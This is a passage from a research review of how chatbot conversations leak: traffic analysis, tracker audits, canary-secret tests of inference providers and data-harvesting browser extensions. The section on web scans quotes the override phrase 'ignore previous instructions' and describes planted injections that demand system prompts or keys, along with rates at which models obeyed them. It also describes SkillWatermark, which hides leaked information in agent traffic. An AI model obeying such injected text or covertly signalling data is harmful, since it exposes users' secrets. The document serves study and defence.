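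For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. But nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, which made them much easier to pick out than they would be in ordinary traffic. So McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what the precision would be if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the topic.

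| Model and provider | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 100% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o (Microsoft) | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

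The figures date from before the providers' fixes, and all of these models are now old.

### When the watched topic is rare

Precision can fall this far because most conversations are about something else, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a state watches a million conversations, of which 100, or one in 10,000, concern a banned protest. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate wrongly flags about 10,000 of the other 999,900. Even if it catches every conversation about the protest, there are about 100 false hits for each true one.

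| False-alarm rate | False hits per million | Precision if it catches all 100 | Precision if it catches 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 91% | 83% |

Because the topic comes up only one time in 10,000, the state needs a false-alarm rate below one in 10,000 for most of its hits to be right. For nine in ten hits to be right, it needs a rate of about one in 90,000.

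This is also a reason to distrust the 100% figures. GPT-4.1 mini's precision of 10.5% implies one false alarm in about 2,300 unrelated conversations, which was probably about the number in the test. If so, a precision of 100% means there were no false alarms in about 2,300 conversations, and the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 770. At that rate, a classifier with 50% recall would have a precision of less than 4%. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the figures are projections from a limited test. They also tested only one narrow question, and someone looking for talk of protest would have to anticipate many different questions.

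The accuracy that surveillance needs depends on what the state does after someone is flagged. If the police arrest everyone flagged, a 1% false-alarm rate means arresting thousands of innocent people, though some governments might accept that. A state can also wait until the same person is flagged a second time. Errors aren't independent in practice, so two false alarms in a row are more common than the 1 in 10,000 that independence would imply. A student of banking law, for example, might keep setting off a money-laundering detector.

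The method works much better on people who are already under suspicion. Suppose the state watches 20 activists, and one in ten of their conversations is about the protest. Out of 1,000 conversations, a classifier might flag all 100 about the protest. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it would also flag nine of the other 900, so 92% of the flagged conversations would be about the protest.

### Fixes and later attacks

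Microsoft's researchers began warning providers about the attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never replied. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research. But providers would be unlikely to notice, because an observer who only records packets leaves nothing in their logs.

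McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences:

- Padding lowered the combined score from 97.5% to 92.9% for Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini.
- Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most models tested, but lowered the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Larger groups also make replies appear in jerks.
- Adding fake packets lowered that model's score from 98.1% to 93.3%, and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

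The researchers call padding only a partial fix. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same research, says padding leaves no practical risk on its Azure cloud service. Both claims can be true, because a high test score doesn't guarantee useful precision when the topic is rare. Without padding, the attack scored 93.4% on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini in the main test, but its projected precision at 50% recall was only 0.4%.

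Padding by a few large companies doesn't protect everyone. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of setting up a chatbot and found full defences in only one. Their attack recovered about 70% of the information in conversations with medical and legal chatbots. The attacker first has many conversations with the chatbot the victim uses and records the traffic. After the attacker captures the victim's traffic, software finds the most similar recordings, and a language model drafts a conversation that would fit the packets and keeps revising it.

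The attack goes well beyond guessing the topic, but it aims for text that is at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so a reconstruction could reach that level and still name the wrong disease.

A larger study from September 2026 had more modest results. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small models on their own server. Using only the traffic from the replies, a classifier sorted new prompts into six categories, such as coding or summarising, with 67% accuracy, compared with 17% by chance. It had to choose among known categories, whereas a real observer also sees conversations that fit none of them. Identifying the model was much easier, with over 95% accuracy, and could help an attacker choose the right classifier.

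*SkillWatermark* combines traffic analysis with planted instructions. The attacker adds hidden signals to a "skill", a set of instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular task. These signals make the agent's traffic pattern vary with the information the attacker wants, so an observer on the network can infer that information from the pattern. Blocking requests to unknown servers might not stop this, because the information is in the size and timing of ordinary traffic.

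### Who could use these methods

| Method | Access needed | Who might want it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction from a general chatbot | An account and many attempts | Thieves looking for personal details or passwords | Telling real data from invented data |
| Extraction from a model tuned on chats | Usually the model's token probabilities, plus a name or part of a record | Fraudsters, stalkers or business rivals | Low success rates |
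| Membership inference | The suspected record and usually token probabilities | Someone trying to link a person to a clinic or service | Results close to chance on large models |
| Topic detection from traffic | A place on the network and sample traffic from each model | States, internet providers or employers | False alarms |
| Reconstruction from traffic | The same, plus use of the same chatbot | Spies or curious colleagues | Padding and wrong details |

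None of these attacks looks profitable for an ordinary thief. Fifty guesses at an email address are worth little when criminals can buy lists of real ones. Passwords are a better target. Mireshghallah and Li cite a count of about 12,000 working keys and passwords in one archive of web pages used to train models, but a thief could search that archive directly.

States have more reason to be interested in traffic. A government may have no power to order a foreign chatbot company to hand over its logs, even if the company's traffic crosses its network. It doesn't need to guess from packet sizes when it can order a local company to hand over the logs.

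Defenders disagree about how urgent these risks are, partly because they have different attackers in mind. Mireshghallah and Li counted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 48% dealt with leaks of training data and only 2% with leaks through agents. They think these priorities should be reversed. That seems right for general chatbots, but much less so for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patients' messages and lets outsiders query it. If the hospital published the model's weights, attackers could make unlimited attempts to extract the messages, and the hospital could never withdraw the model.

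Protecting traffic from this kind of analysis requires the provider to send extra data and reply more slowly, while the user bears the risk if it doesn't. That risk is small for someone in a café asking about a hospital bill and could be serious for someone asking about a banned protest. Microsoft advises worried users to choose a provider with defences, turn off streaming where possible or use a VPN, a service that sends their traffic through an encrypted tunnel. A VPN hides the chatbot's address from the local network, but the VPN company can still see the packets' sizes and timing. These measures don't protect traffic that someone has already recorded, which they can analyse again with better classifiers as they appear.

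## Measurements of deployed services: web scans, tracker audits and planted secrets

Researchers have also studied the public web and chatbot services in everyday use. One team searched web pages for planted instructions and found very few designed to collect data. Another recorded what chatbot sites send to advertising and analytics companies and found a lot of routine leakage. A third hid fake passwords in prompts, waited for someone to try them, and found strong evidence that thieves were reading prompts at several inference providers.

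### Planted instructions on public web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of public web pages. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). It looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions" and variations on it.

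News articles and tutorials about prompt injection contain the same phrases as real injections, so two reviewers checked the matches, often in groups of near-identical cases, and kept only text meant as an instruction to an AI system. The team also searched Censys and Shodan, which catalogue internet-connected servers, and added about 3,300 cases this way. In total they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

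Only the Common Crawl results show how common injections are, because the team searched the other two services for pages with known injection phrases. In Common Crawl, about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000 contained an injection. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common template was an instruction to return random numbers.

The researchers read the injections and sorted them by apparent purpose. Some had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

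| Objective | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI companies from reusing what is on the page | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain data from the AI system | 13 | 10 |

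Fewer than one injection in a thousand was an attempt to get data. Nine of the 13 were requests for the system prompt, which belongs to the operator. The other four were requests for secrets such as access keys. One instructed the model to post Facebook's secret keys on a public forum. Another instructed it to email a complete copy of its prompt data along with a limerick about cheese. This sounds more like a prank than attempted theft, but a model that obeyed might also have sent the user's messages.

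The paper's table of objectives also has a row called "Personal Information", with 2,141 injections on 1,501 hosts. These injections tell AI systems not to collect or reuse personal information on the page, such as someone's biography, and Khodayari and colleagues list them as defensive. Counting them as attempts to steal personal data would make such attempts seem about 165 times as common as they were.

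Some other defensive injections closely resemble data theft. In 598 cases, the page contained a trap for bots, such as an instruction to contact an outside server. One trap included an instruction to send the name of the bot's model and the answer to a sum. This is technically close to how ShadowLeak got data out of Gmail, but the website's owner learns little more than which bot has visited.

In Common Crawl, the sites' own operators placed about 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that sites host for others, such as job adverts, and only about 2% were in visitors' comments and posts. An attacker who wanted to reach a popular site's readers without owning the site would usually need to put the injection in hosted material or a visitor post. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection then, which is more typical of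 a standing notice to AI companies than of an attempt to steal data.

### Do models obey them?

The team then tested whether these injections work. They took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each page in four formats. A person read all 5,200 answers. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of them, or 1.6%.

| How the model received the page | Instruction followed | Run failed with an error |
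|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows an instruction was in a hidden comment or in white letters on a white background, so the instruction looks like part of the article. The low rates for HTML and raw responses are weak evidence of safety, because many of those runs failed when the page was too long for the model. In six runs, a model flagged the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

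These rates are much lower than in laboratory studies where researchers refined an injection against a particular chatbot, probably because few website owners test their injections. They also measure how often a model followed an injected instruction, such as switching to German, rather than how often data was stolen. The models had no mailbox to search and no tool for sending anything out, so following every instruction would not have exposed any user data.

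### What a keyword scan can't find

An attacker who wants an employee's emails has little reason to post instructions on a public website. They can put the instructions in an email to the employee, as in EchoLeak, or in a shared document or PDF, none of which ends up in a web archive. Common Crawl also contains little content from behind logins, where many customer-support assistants and social media feeds are found. A malicious site could show its instructions only to AI agents and serve the crawler a harmless page.

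Even on public pages, the search would have missed an injection worded like office mail, as EchoLeak's was, because it would contain none of the listed phrases. Khodayari and colleagues say they may also have missed injections that were disguised, written in languages other than English or placed inside images, and they call their count a lower bound.

The scan shows that crude, openly posted attempts to steal data through chatbots were very rare in October 2025, over a year ago. A Google analysis cited in the paper found that malicious injections on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If attempts at data theft had grown at that rate, a sample this size would still have contained only about 17, but a single attempt might be enough for an attacker who knows which assistant a company uses.

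### How private text gets into a page title

Trackers are far more common than injections, though it is debatable whether the companies behind them should be called attackers. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027), a security conference paper, audited the websites of 42 chatbots in May 2026, of which 25 were general chatbots and 17 specialised in education, health or law.

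The researchers opened an account on each site that offered one, accepted any cookie notice and used the chatbot in an otherwise clean browser. They asked general chatbots about the weather in one conversation and for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood in another, then switched between the two. They asked specialist chatbots one general question and one sensitive question, such as one about anxiety and medication or about immigration status. They recorded everything the browser sent to other companies and searched it for the questions, the conversation titles and the account's email address. They left out companies that only provide hosting, payments or other infrastructure.

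| | General chatbots (25) | Specialist chatbots (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent conversation titles to trackers | 13 | 8 |
| Sent the user's exact words to trackers | 4 | 5 |
| Sent titles or prompts, and also the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Sent both to the same company | 8 | 7 |
| Average requests per prompt | 540 | 353 |
| Share of those requests that went to trackers | 22% | 40% |

The specialist figures count iAsk twice because the researchers tested its ordinary search tool and its "companion" mode separately. The overall totals, 21 chatbots that sent titles and nine that sent exact prompts, both include iAsk twice.

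Most chatbots give each conversation a short title so that the user can find it again. The site shows this title in a sidebar and often also uses it as the web page's title, which appears on the browser tab. Analytics scripts have long collected page titles because, on an ordinary site, they show which pages people visit. A script that sends its owner the title "Men's Running Shoes" from a shoe shop's site can send "Hospital bill dispute" from a chatbot's site, even if nobody designed it to collect conversations.

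To find out when the data was sent, Bekos and colleagues repeated the test on nine of the general chatbots with a modified browser that logs what every script reads. Six of the nine sent out a title or prompt as soon as the user submitted a question. All nine did so when the user went back to an earlier chat, because the tracker recorded this as a visit to a new page and sent the page's title. Deleting a conversation on Writesonic also sent its title to Google Analytics. An audit that only submits a question would therefore miss some of these leaks.

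Exact prompts leaked in other ways. You.com put the user's question in the page's web address, so any tracker that recorded the address also got the question. Each prompt appeared in an average of 92 requests to Google. ZenoChat and Writesonic used Microsoft Clarity, which reads the text on a page, including what visitors type, so that the site's owner can replay what they did. It captured the question before the chatbot had made a title for it.

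A prompt can reveal much more than a title. If the woman with the hospital bill used one of these sites, the title might reveal to a tracker only that she is disputing a bill, while the prompt could include her illness and her insurer.

### Joining a conversation to a name

A tracker usually recognises a returning visitor by a number stored in a cookie, without needing the visitor's identity. But some trackers also collect the email address that people enter when they sign up. A company that receives both the address and the conversation titles may be able to identify the person who had the conversations.

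Bekos and colleagues found this combination on eight general chatbots:

- Writesonic and You.com sent the email address and the conversation data in the same request.
- ChatOn, DeepSeek, Manus and ZenoChat sent them in separate requests that carried the same identifier.
- Kimi and PolyBuzz sent them to the same company with no shared identifier, so the company would have to match them by something less certain, such as the IP address.

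Writesonic was the worst of these, sending both the user's email address and the conversation title to six companies. Character.AI, ChatGPT and QuillBot sent the email address to one company and the title to another. Genspark and Grok sent titles but no email addresses.

Some sites first ran the email address through a hash function, which turns each address into a fixed code. This gives little protection against a large advertising company, because it can compute the codes for all the addresses it already knows and look for a match.

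The companies behind the trackers also see people across several services. More than 70% of the tracker requests from the general chatbots went to four companies (Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta), so someone who switched chatbots to keep two subjects apart might still be sending both to the same company.

### Specialist chatbots

The specialist sites sent a larger share of their requests to trackers than the general ones did, which is worrying because people probably tell a legal or therapy chatbot more than they would tell a general one. AI Lawyer sent Meta and ByteDance the conversation title and the user's email address in the same request. iAsk's companion mode, which offers emotional support, sent out the user's exact words and an unscrambled email address.

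But this was the only one of the seven health services that passed on conversation content. About 3% of the health services' tracker requests contained a title, a prompt or an email address, compared with 9% for legal chatbots and 24% for education. One site, SciSpace, accounted for about 80% of the leaking requests in education. These averages therefore reflect a few badly configured sites more than health, legal or education chatbots in general.

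### Removed trackers, lawsuits and replies

ChatGPT and Grok both sent conversation titles to trackers when the researchers first tested them in May. Both had removed the trackers before the second round of tests, and the team confirmed this before submitting the paper. The current leaks are therefore mostly on smaller services. Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI were audited and are not among the 21. This is a little less reassuring for Gemini and Meta AI, because the researchers did not count data that stayed within the chatbot's own company. Google could have received the title of a Gemini chat through its own trackers without the study recording a leak.

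Users have filed at least three proposed class actions over trackers on chatbot sites. *Doe v. Perplexity AI*, filed in March 2026, also names Meta and Google as defendants. *Lim v. OpenAI Global* and *Couture v. OpenAI Global* followed in May. According to Bekos and colleagues, the complaints allege that the trackers passed information about users' conversations to other companies. The audit partly supports the claims against OpenAI, since it found ChatGPT titles going to Meta in May. It found no leaks from Perplexity, but the researchers tested that site about two months after the lawsuit began, so the result doesn't show whether it leaked data earlier.

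The team reported its findings to the other companies. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the report to the responsible staff, and Genspark and ChatOn confirmed that they had received it. TheLawGPT fixed the problem by changing its tracker's settings. The ease of this fix supports the researchers' view that many operators had installed standard analytics tools without thinking about what a chatbot's page titles contain. This explanation offers users limited reassurance, because several of the companies had promised in their privacy notices not to sell or share data for targeted advertising.

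The audit shows only what trackers received. Google and Meta could have used these titles to choose adverts or matched them to people, but nobody has shown that they did. The researchers tested from a single location in the eastern United States over two weeks, using free accounts on websites, not phone apps. They always accepted cookies, so someone who refuses them might be better protected. Most of the leaking chatbots sent more to trackers when the user had signed up with a Gmail address, but the researchers ran each test only once per account, which isn't enough to confirm this odd result.

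Users can block tracking scripts with a browser tool, which would have stopped the leaks the researchers saw. It wouldn't protect a prompt once it reaches the company's servers.

### Two million prompts with fake secrets

Outsiders normally can't see what happens on those servers, but a canary can alert them if someone tries to use what they have read there. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported that his team at the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing canaries.

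The experiment ran from July to November 2026. The planted secrets included passwords, web addresses and access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys worked, but they belonged to empty accounts that recorded every use. Each secret went into a single prompt, sent to a single provider (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*).

Suppose the team sends a key through a router to an inference provider, in a prompt marked for zero data retention, and three hours later someone tries to log in with that key. The key has never been anywhere else, so someone along that route must have read the prompt. The team also knows which model, router and privacy setting it used.

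To work out which companies were on a route, the team put a link to an image in each request, so that any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. It also sent slightly faulty requests, because each router tends to wrap its own error message around the one it gets from the next company. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026).

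Some canaries are stronger evidence of theft than others. Software may open a link automatically to check it for malware or make a preview, so an opened link shows that something read the prompt but not that anyone stole it. Logging in to a stranger's cloud account and searching it for passwords is much harder to explain innocently. The pattern of use also suggests that the secrets weren't stolen from Dragos itself. Nearly every key sent to one provider within a few hours was used, whereas a thief who took the keys from Dragos should have used ones from all over the experiment.

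### Three breached providers

Dragos concluded that attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, the first by mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them.

The largest theft was in late October. During a few short periods, the team sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider, each in its own request, and the attacker got all of them. Some of the keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which Dragos took to mean that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived at the provider. Dragos's prompts were presumably mixed in with everyone else's, so the attacker probably got real customers' requests as well.

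The thieves tried some keys within hours. KBY Technologies lists what they did next:

1. They checked that the key worked.
2. They listed the files stored in the account and searched two AWS services that hold passwords and other secrets.
3. They tried to switch on the AI models that AWS rents out, and to create new keys for using them.
4. They tried to add users of their own, so that they could get back in if the owner cancelled the stolen key.

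This took tens of thousands of requests to AWS, which suggests that the attacker automated most of them. Secrets from two of the providers turned up together on one rented server almost as soon as Dragos had sent them, so the same attacker had probably broken into both. On November 1 this attacker also began using ARTEX, a tool that uses a language model to look for weaknesses in computer systems, but only to check that the keys still worked.

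The thieves wanted cloud accounts, for the secrets in them and for free use of AI models. Their purpose is unusually clear because the researchers could watch them at work. Most evidence about stolen chats does not show what happens after the data leave.

But the method can only detect people who use what they steal. A fake AWS key would never reveal a thief who was looking for medical secrets or a competitor's plans. The experiment therefore shows that attackers search prompts for credentials, but not whether they also keep the conversations, which would take very little effort.

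### Resellers who read the logs

Other people got hold of the secrets without breaking into anything. On some online marketplaces, anyone can offer access to AI models, and each request goes to the cheapest seller. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that some sellers set very low prices, switched on logging and read what customers sent. Some of this cheap access also ran on stolen keys, so a key stolen from one person's prompt could be used to run a service that reads someone else's.

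These sellers seem to have been amateurs compared with the attackers who broke into providers. They used what looked like home internet connections, opened the planted links in a browser and tried passwords by hand. One person in France typed in the passwords from two prompts one by one, trying to log in to a server with full administrator rights.

Customers may not know that their requests are going to such a marketplace. Dragos found a router that was quietly passing some of its traffic to one. The router's operator later said this had stopped.

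### Prompts marked for zero data retention

Many of the leaked prompts carried a request not to store them. In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention. If an attacker copies requests as they come in, deleting the provider's copy later doesn't protect them.

The setting can also fail without an attacker. Dragos reported that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had been opening the planted links. From July to October, the laboratory opened the links in over half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero data retention or no data collection. The same happened with prompts sent to American companies that resell the laboratory's models.

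Automatic scanning might explain most of this, but probably not the activity on one link. Someone posted that link in a chat on the workplace app Feishu 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have got the rest from a stored copy.

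*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises the Chinese AI company MiniMax's own explanation for some opened links, published on November 24. MiniMax said that its security software had copied links from some forwarded requests, saved them in a log and opened some of them. Some of these requests were marked for zero data retention. MiniMax said it had since switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the links. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or replies had reached anyone else. Dragos didn't name the laboratory in its report, so MiniMax's notice can't be treated as an admission that it was that laboratory.

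More generally, the customer's agreement is with the first company on the route, which can only ask the next one not to store a prompt. Customers can use canaries to check whether the next company has complied.

### OpenRouter's response

Many of the affected services were available through OpenRouter, a large router for developers. On November 22, OpenRouter reported in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers. It had also taken 125 endpoints (each is one provider's version of one model) off its list of those eligible for zero data retention, some only as a precaution. It said it had notified all customers who might be affected and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

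OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to keep testing its providers, and is checking whether any of them pass requests on to other companies. The 125 endpoints must pass checks before becoming eligible again. These steps are sensible, but they show that OpenRouter had been offering a privacy guarantee without testing it in this way.

Three providers published their own accounts, which Cornelißen compares:

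| Provider | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published an access token by mistake. Someone used it to download stored samples of prompts and searched them for credentials | Three models, mainly on four days in June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked some of its usual protections and could read requests as it handled them | One DeepSeek model used through OpenRouter, October 21 to November 8 |
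| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own service, where others may have read or stored them | Some MiniMax requests, no dates given |

*Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the samples taken from Together AI included five fake credentials planted by security researchers. The planted credentials and the dates would fit the earliest of the three breaches Dragos reported, though Dragos hasn't said which providers it meant. Together AI had collected the samples for software testing. It has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts, which would have helped here because the samples would not have been stored.

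Customers can also partly protect themselves. OpenRouter has a setting that sends requests only to endpoints eligible for zero data retention, and another that excludes providers which may store data. Opting out of training isn't enough, because providers can still keep the prompts. Dragos recommends that customers choose providers by hand, avoid reseller marketplaces and plant their own canaries. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat every password or key they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

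### How far the canary results reach

Dragos has an interest in making the problem look serious, since it sells security products and the title of Moore's report says that companies need canaries. Outsiders can't easily check its account of the three providers and the Chinese laboratory because it didn't name them. OpenRouter investigated the findings and removed three providers because of them, but it hasn't named those providers either, and they may not be the three Dragos described. Four other companies have admitted to leaks or to opening links. These actions and admissions would be hard to explain if Dragos had made up much of its account.

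The two million prompts can't be used to calculate a theft rate. Dragos didn't spread them evenly across providers, and the largest theft it found involved only a couple of hundred of them. Dividing stolen prompts by all prompts would make theft look extremely rare, even though someone who used an affected provider during those few periods in October would have had everything they sent stolen.

The results also apply mainly to companies that run or resell other companies' models. A prompt typed into ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude usually passes through fewer companies. Dragos noticed large American providers returning to links after a request, in one case more than two months later. That suggests they kept some of the data for a while, but doesn't show that anyone stole it.

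## Case reports: browser extensions that collect conversations

A browser extension can copy a conversation before any of these companies receive it. Extensions are small programs that add features to a browser, such as ad blocking, and many need permission to read the pages a user visits. Because a chatbot's page shows the conversation as readable text, an extension with this permission can copy it no matter how well the provider secures its systems.

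Some extensions read the text displayed on the page. Others insert code between the page and the browser functions it uses to send and receive messages, so every prompt and reply passes through the extension. The security company Secure Annex calls this kind of collection "prompt poaching".

G DATA's *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026) cites an estimate that AI-related Chrome extensions had 115 million users by March 2026. But the largest known case involved a product that people installed to protect their privacy.

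### Urban VPN

In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free VPN extension for Chrome and Microsoft Edge, had been copying its users' chats for five months. The Chrome version had 6 million users, a rating of 4.7 stars and a "Featured" badge, which Google gives to extensions only after its staff review them.

The copying began with version 5.5.0, released on July 9, 2025. Browsers update extensions automatically, so people who had installed the VPN years earlier got the new code without doing anything. Koi reported that the extension copied conversations from ten chatbots, but named only eight: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI.

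Suppose the woman with the hospital bill had installed the extension in 2024 to use the Wi-Fi in cafés. After the July update, this would have happened each time she used ChatGPT:

1. The extension noticed that she had opened ChatGPT and added a script written for that site to the page.
2. The script intercepted everything the page sent to OpenAI and everything that came back.
3. It picked out her prompts, the replies, the times, the conversation's identifier and the model she was using.
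4. Another part of the extension compressed all this and sent it to Urban VPN's servers.

The extension copied conversations even when the VPN was off, and Koi found no setting that would stop this, so users could only stop it by uninstalling the extension. Its "AI protection" feature warned people who were about to give a chatbot personal details such as an email address, but turning the warnings on or off had no effect on the copying. The extension could therefore warn a user not to give ChatGPT an email address and then send the same message to its own servers.

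The publisher, Urban Cyber Security, is affiliated with BiScience, a data broker (a company that collects and sells information about people). Secure Annex had already found that BiScience gathered browsing histories from millions of people, linked the histories to lasting device identifiers, and supplied other developers with code to collect more.

Urban VPN did disclose some of this, but users got a different account depending on where they looked:

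- In the Chrome store, the publisher declared that it didn't sell data to third parties "outside of the approved use cases". The listing mentioned web history and website content but not AI chats.
- The consent screen mentioned "ChatAI communication" among the data the extension processed to protect the user.
- In the privacy policy, the publisher wrote that it collected prompts and replies and disclosed prompts "for marketing analytics purposes". It shared browsing data with BiScience, which turned the raw data into commercial "insights" for its business partners.

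The Hacker News (2025) dates the updated policy to June 25, two weeks before the new code arrived. Users who reread the policy during those two weeks could have learned of the change in advance, but people who had installed the extension earlier never saw the new consent screen. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls this a grey area, in which a company technically discloses something that most people would never knowingly accept. That description is generous, because the publisher presented the copying as protection.

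TechNadu's *Urban VPN AI Chat Data Collection Raises Security Concerns* reports that Google did not immediately respond to questions. By about December 17, the publisher's extensions had disappeared from the Chrome store, though Malwarebytes doesn't say whether Google or the publisher removed them. The Edge versions Koi identified were still available from Microsoft.

The extension later returned to Chrome. The Chrome Web Store's *Urban VPN Proxy* page lists a version from February 12, 2026, and a later copy lists one from March 13. The page no longer includes the text about AI protection but still has the declaration about not selling data. It doesn't show whether the extension still copies chats.

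Tom's Guide's *Urban VPN has released its own in-house protocol*, from around spring 2026, found that the publisher's policy still covered AI prompts and outputs and allowed sharing them with BiScience. The company's website also had a "Do not sell" page, with steps for users who wanted it "to stop selling your data anonymously to 3rd parties". This is hard to reconcile with the declaration in the Chrome store. Tom's Guide asked the company why it collected and sold user data, and got no reply.

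### Eight million installs

Koi found the same code in three other products from the publisher, each listed in both stores. Of the four products' eight listings, only Urban Ad Blocker for Edge lacked a "Featured" badge.

| Extension | Chrome | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Urban VPN Proxy | 6,000,000 | 1,323,622 |
| 1ClickVPN Proxy | 600,000 | 36,459 |
| Urban Browser Guard | 40,000 | 12,624 |
| Urban Ad Blocker | 10,000 | 6,476 |
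| Total | 6,650,000 | 1,379,181 |

Together the extensions had about 8.03 million installs. Some press reports confused installs with conversations. Wilkins wrote in *Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Being Harvested and Sold for Profit* that data brokers had bought over six million conversations, but six million is the number of people using the Chrome version of the VPN. Koi did not say how many conversations were collected, and any outsider would find them hard to count because the copies are on the publisher's servers.

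The number of installs is a poor guide to the number of conversations collected. Someone who uses the extension in two browsers may be counted twice, and someone who never uses a chatbot has no chats to collect. People who uninstalled it in October aren't in a December total, although the publisher may still have their chats from the summer. If a quarter of the 8 million installs belonged to people who had 40 conversations each, the publisher would have 80 million conversations, but if only 2% belonged to people who had five each, it would have 800,000. These assumptions are invented, but nothing in Koi's report rules out either set.

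### Extensions that hid the copying

OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two extensions whose users, unlike Urban VPN's, could not have learned from the privacy policy that their conversations were being collected. "Chat GPT for Chrome with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet & DeepSeek AI" had 600,000 users, and "AI Sidebar with Deepseek, ChatGPT, Claude and more" had 300,000. Both imitated a legitimate product from AITOPIA that lets people talk to several chatbots in a panel beside any web page. The panel worked in the copies too, so users had little reason to be suspicious.

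Each extension asked for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". If the user agreed, it copied their ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the addresses of all their open tabs, and sent everything to the operators' servers every 30 minutes. These addresses can contain search terms, the names of a company's internal systems and sometimes codes that keep a user logged in. The developer of the first extension wrote in its privacy policy that it did not collect personal information. When a user uninstalled one of the extensions, it opened the other's store page in a new tab.

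Microsoft investigated the same two extensions and reported in March 2026 that it had seen their activity in more than 20,000 enterprise tenants (organisations' separate areas of its cloud). It found that later updates switched data collection back on for users who had declined it. In some cases, AI-driven browsers had downloaded the extensions without the user's explicit approval. Microsoft and OX Security agree that the extensions took prompts and replies, but Microsoft describes the stolen text as excerpts of chats, whereas OX Security describes complete conversations.

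The evidence is less clear for an extension called ChatGPT Ad Blocker. It promised to remove the adverts that OpenAI had begun showing to people on free accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) found that the ad blocking was switched off, but that the extension could copy the ChatGPT page and send it to a private channel on Discord, a messaging service. It also fetched new settings every hour, which would have let its developer change its behaviour without asking users.

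DomainTools concluded that the extension's main purpose was to steal full conversations. However, the code it describes removed any block of text longer than 150 characters before sending the page, so most replies would have lost much of their text. Short prompts and sidebar titles would have remained. The messages in the Discord channel were labelled as reports of adverts, so part of the code could have been a clumsy tool for reporting adverts that got through. That wouldn't explain why the ad blocker blocked nothing. DomainTools doesn't say how many users the extension had.

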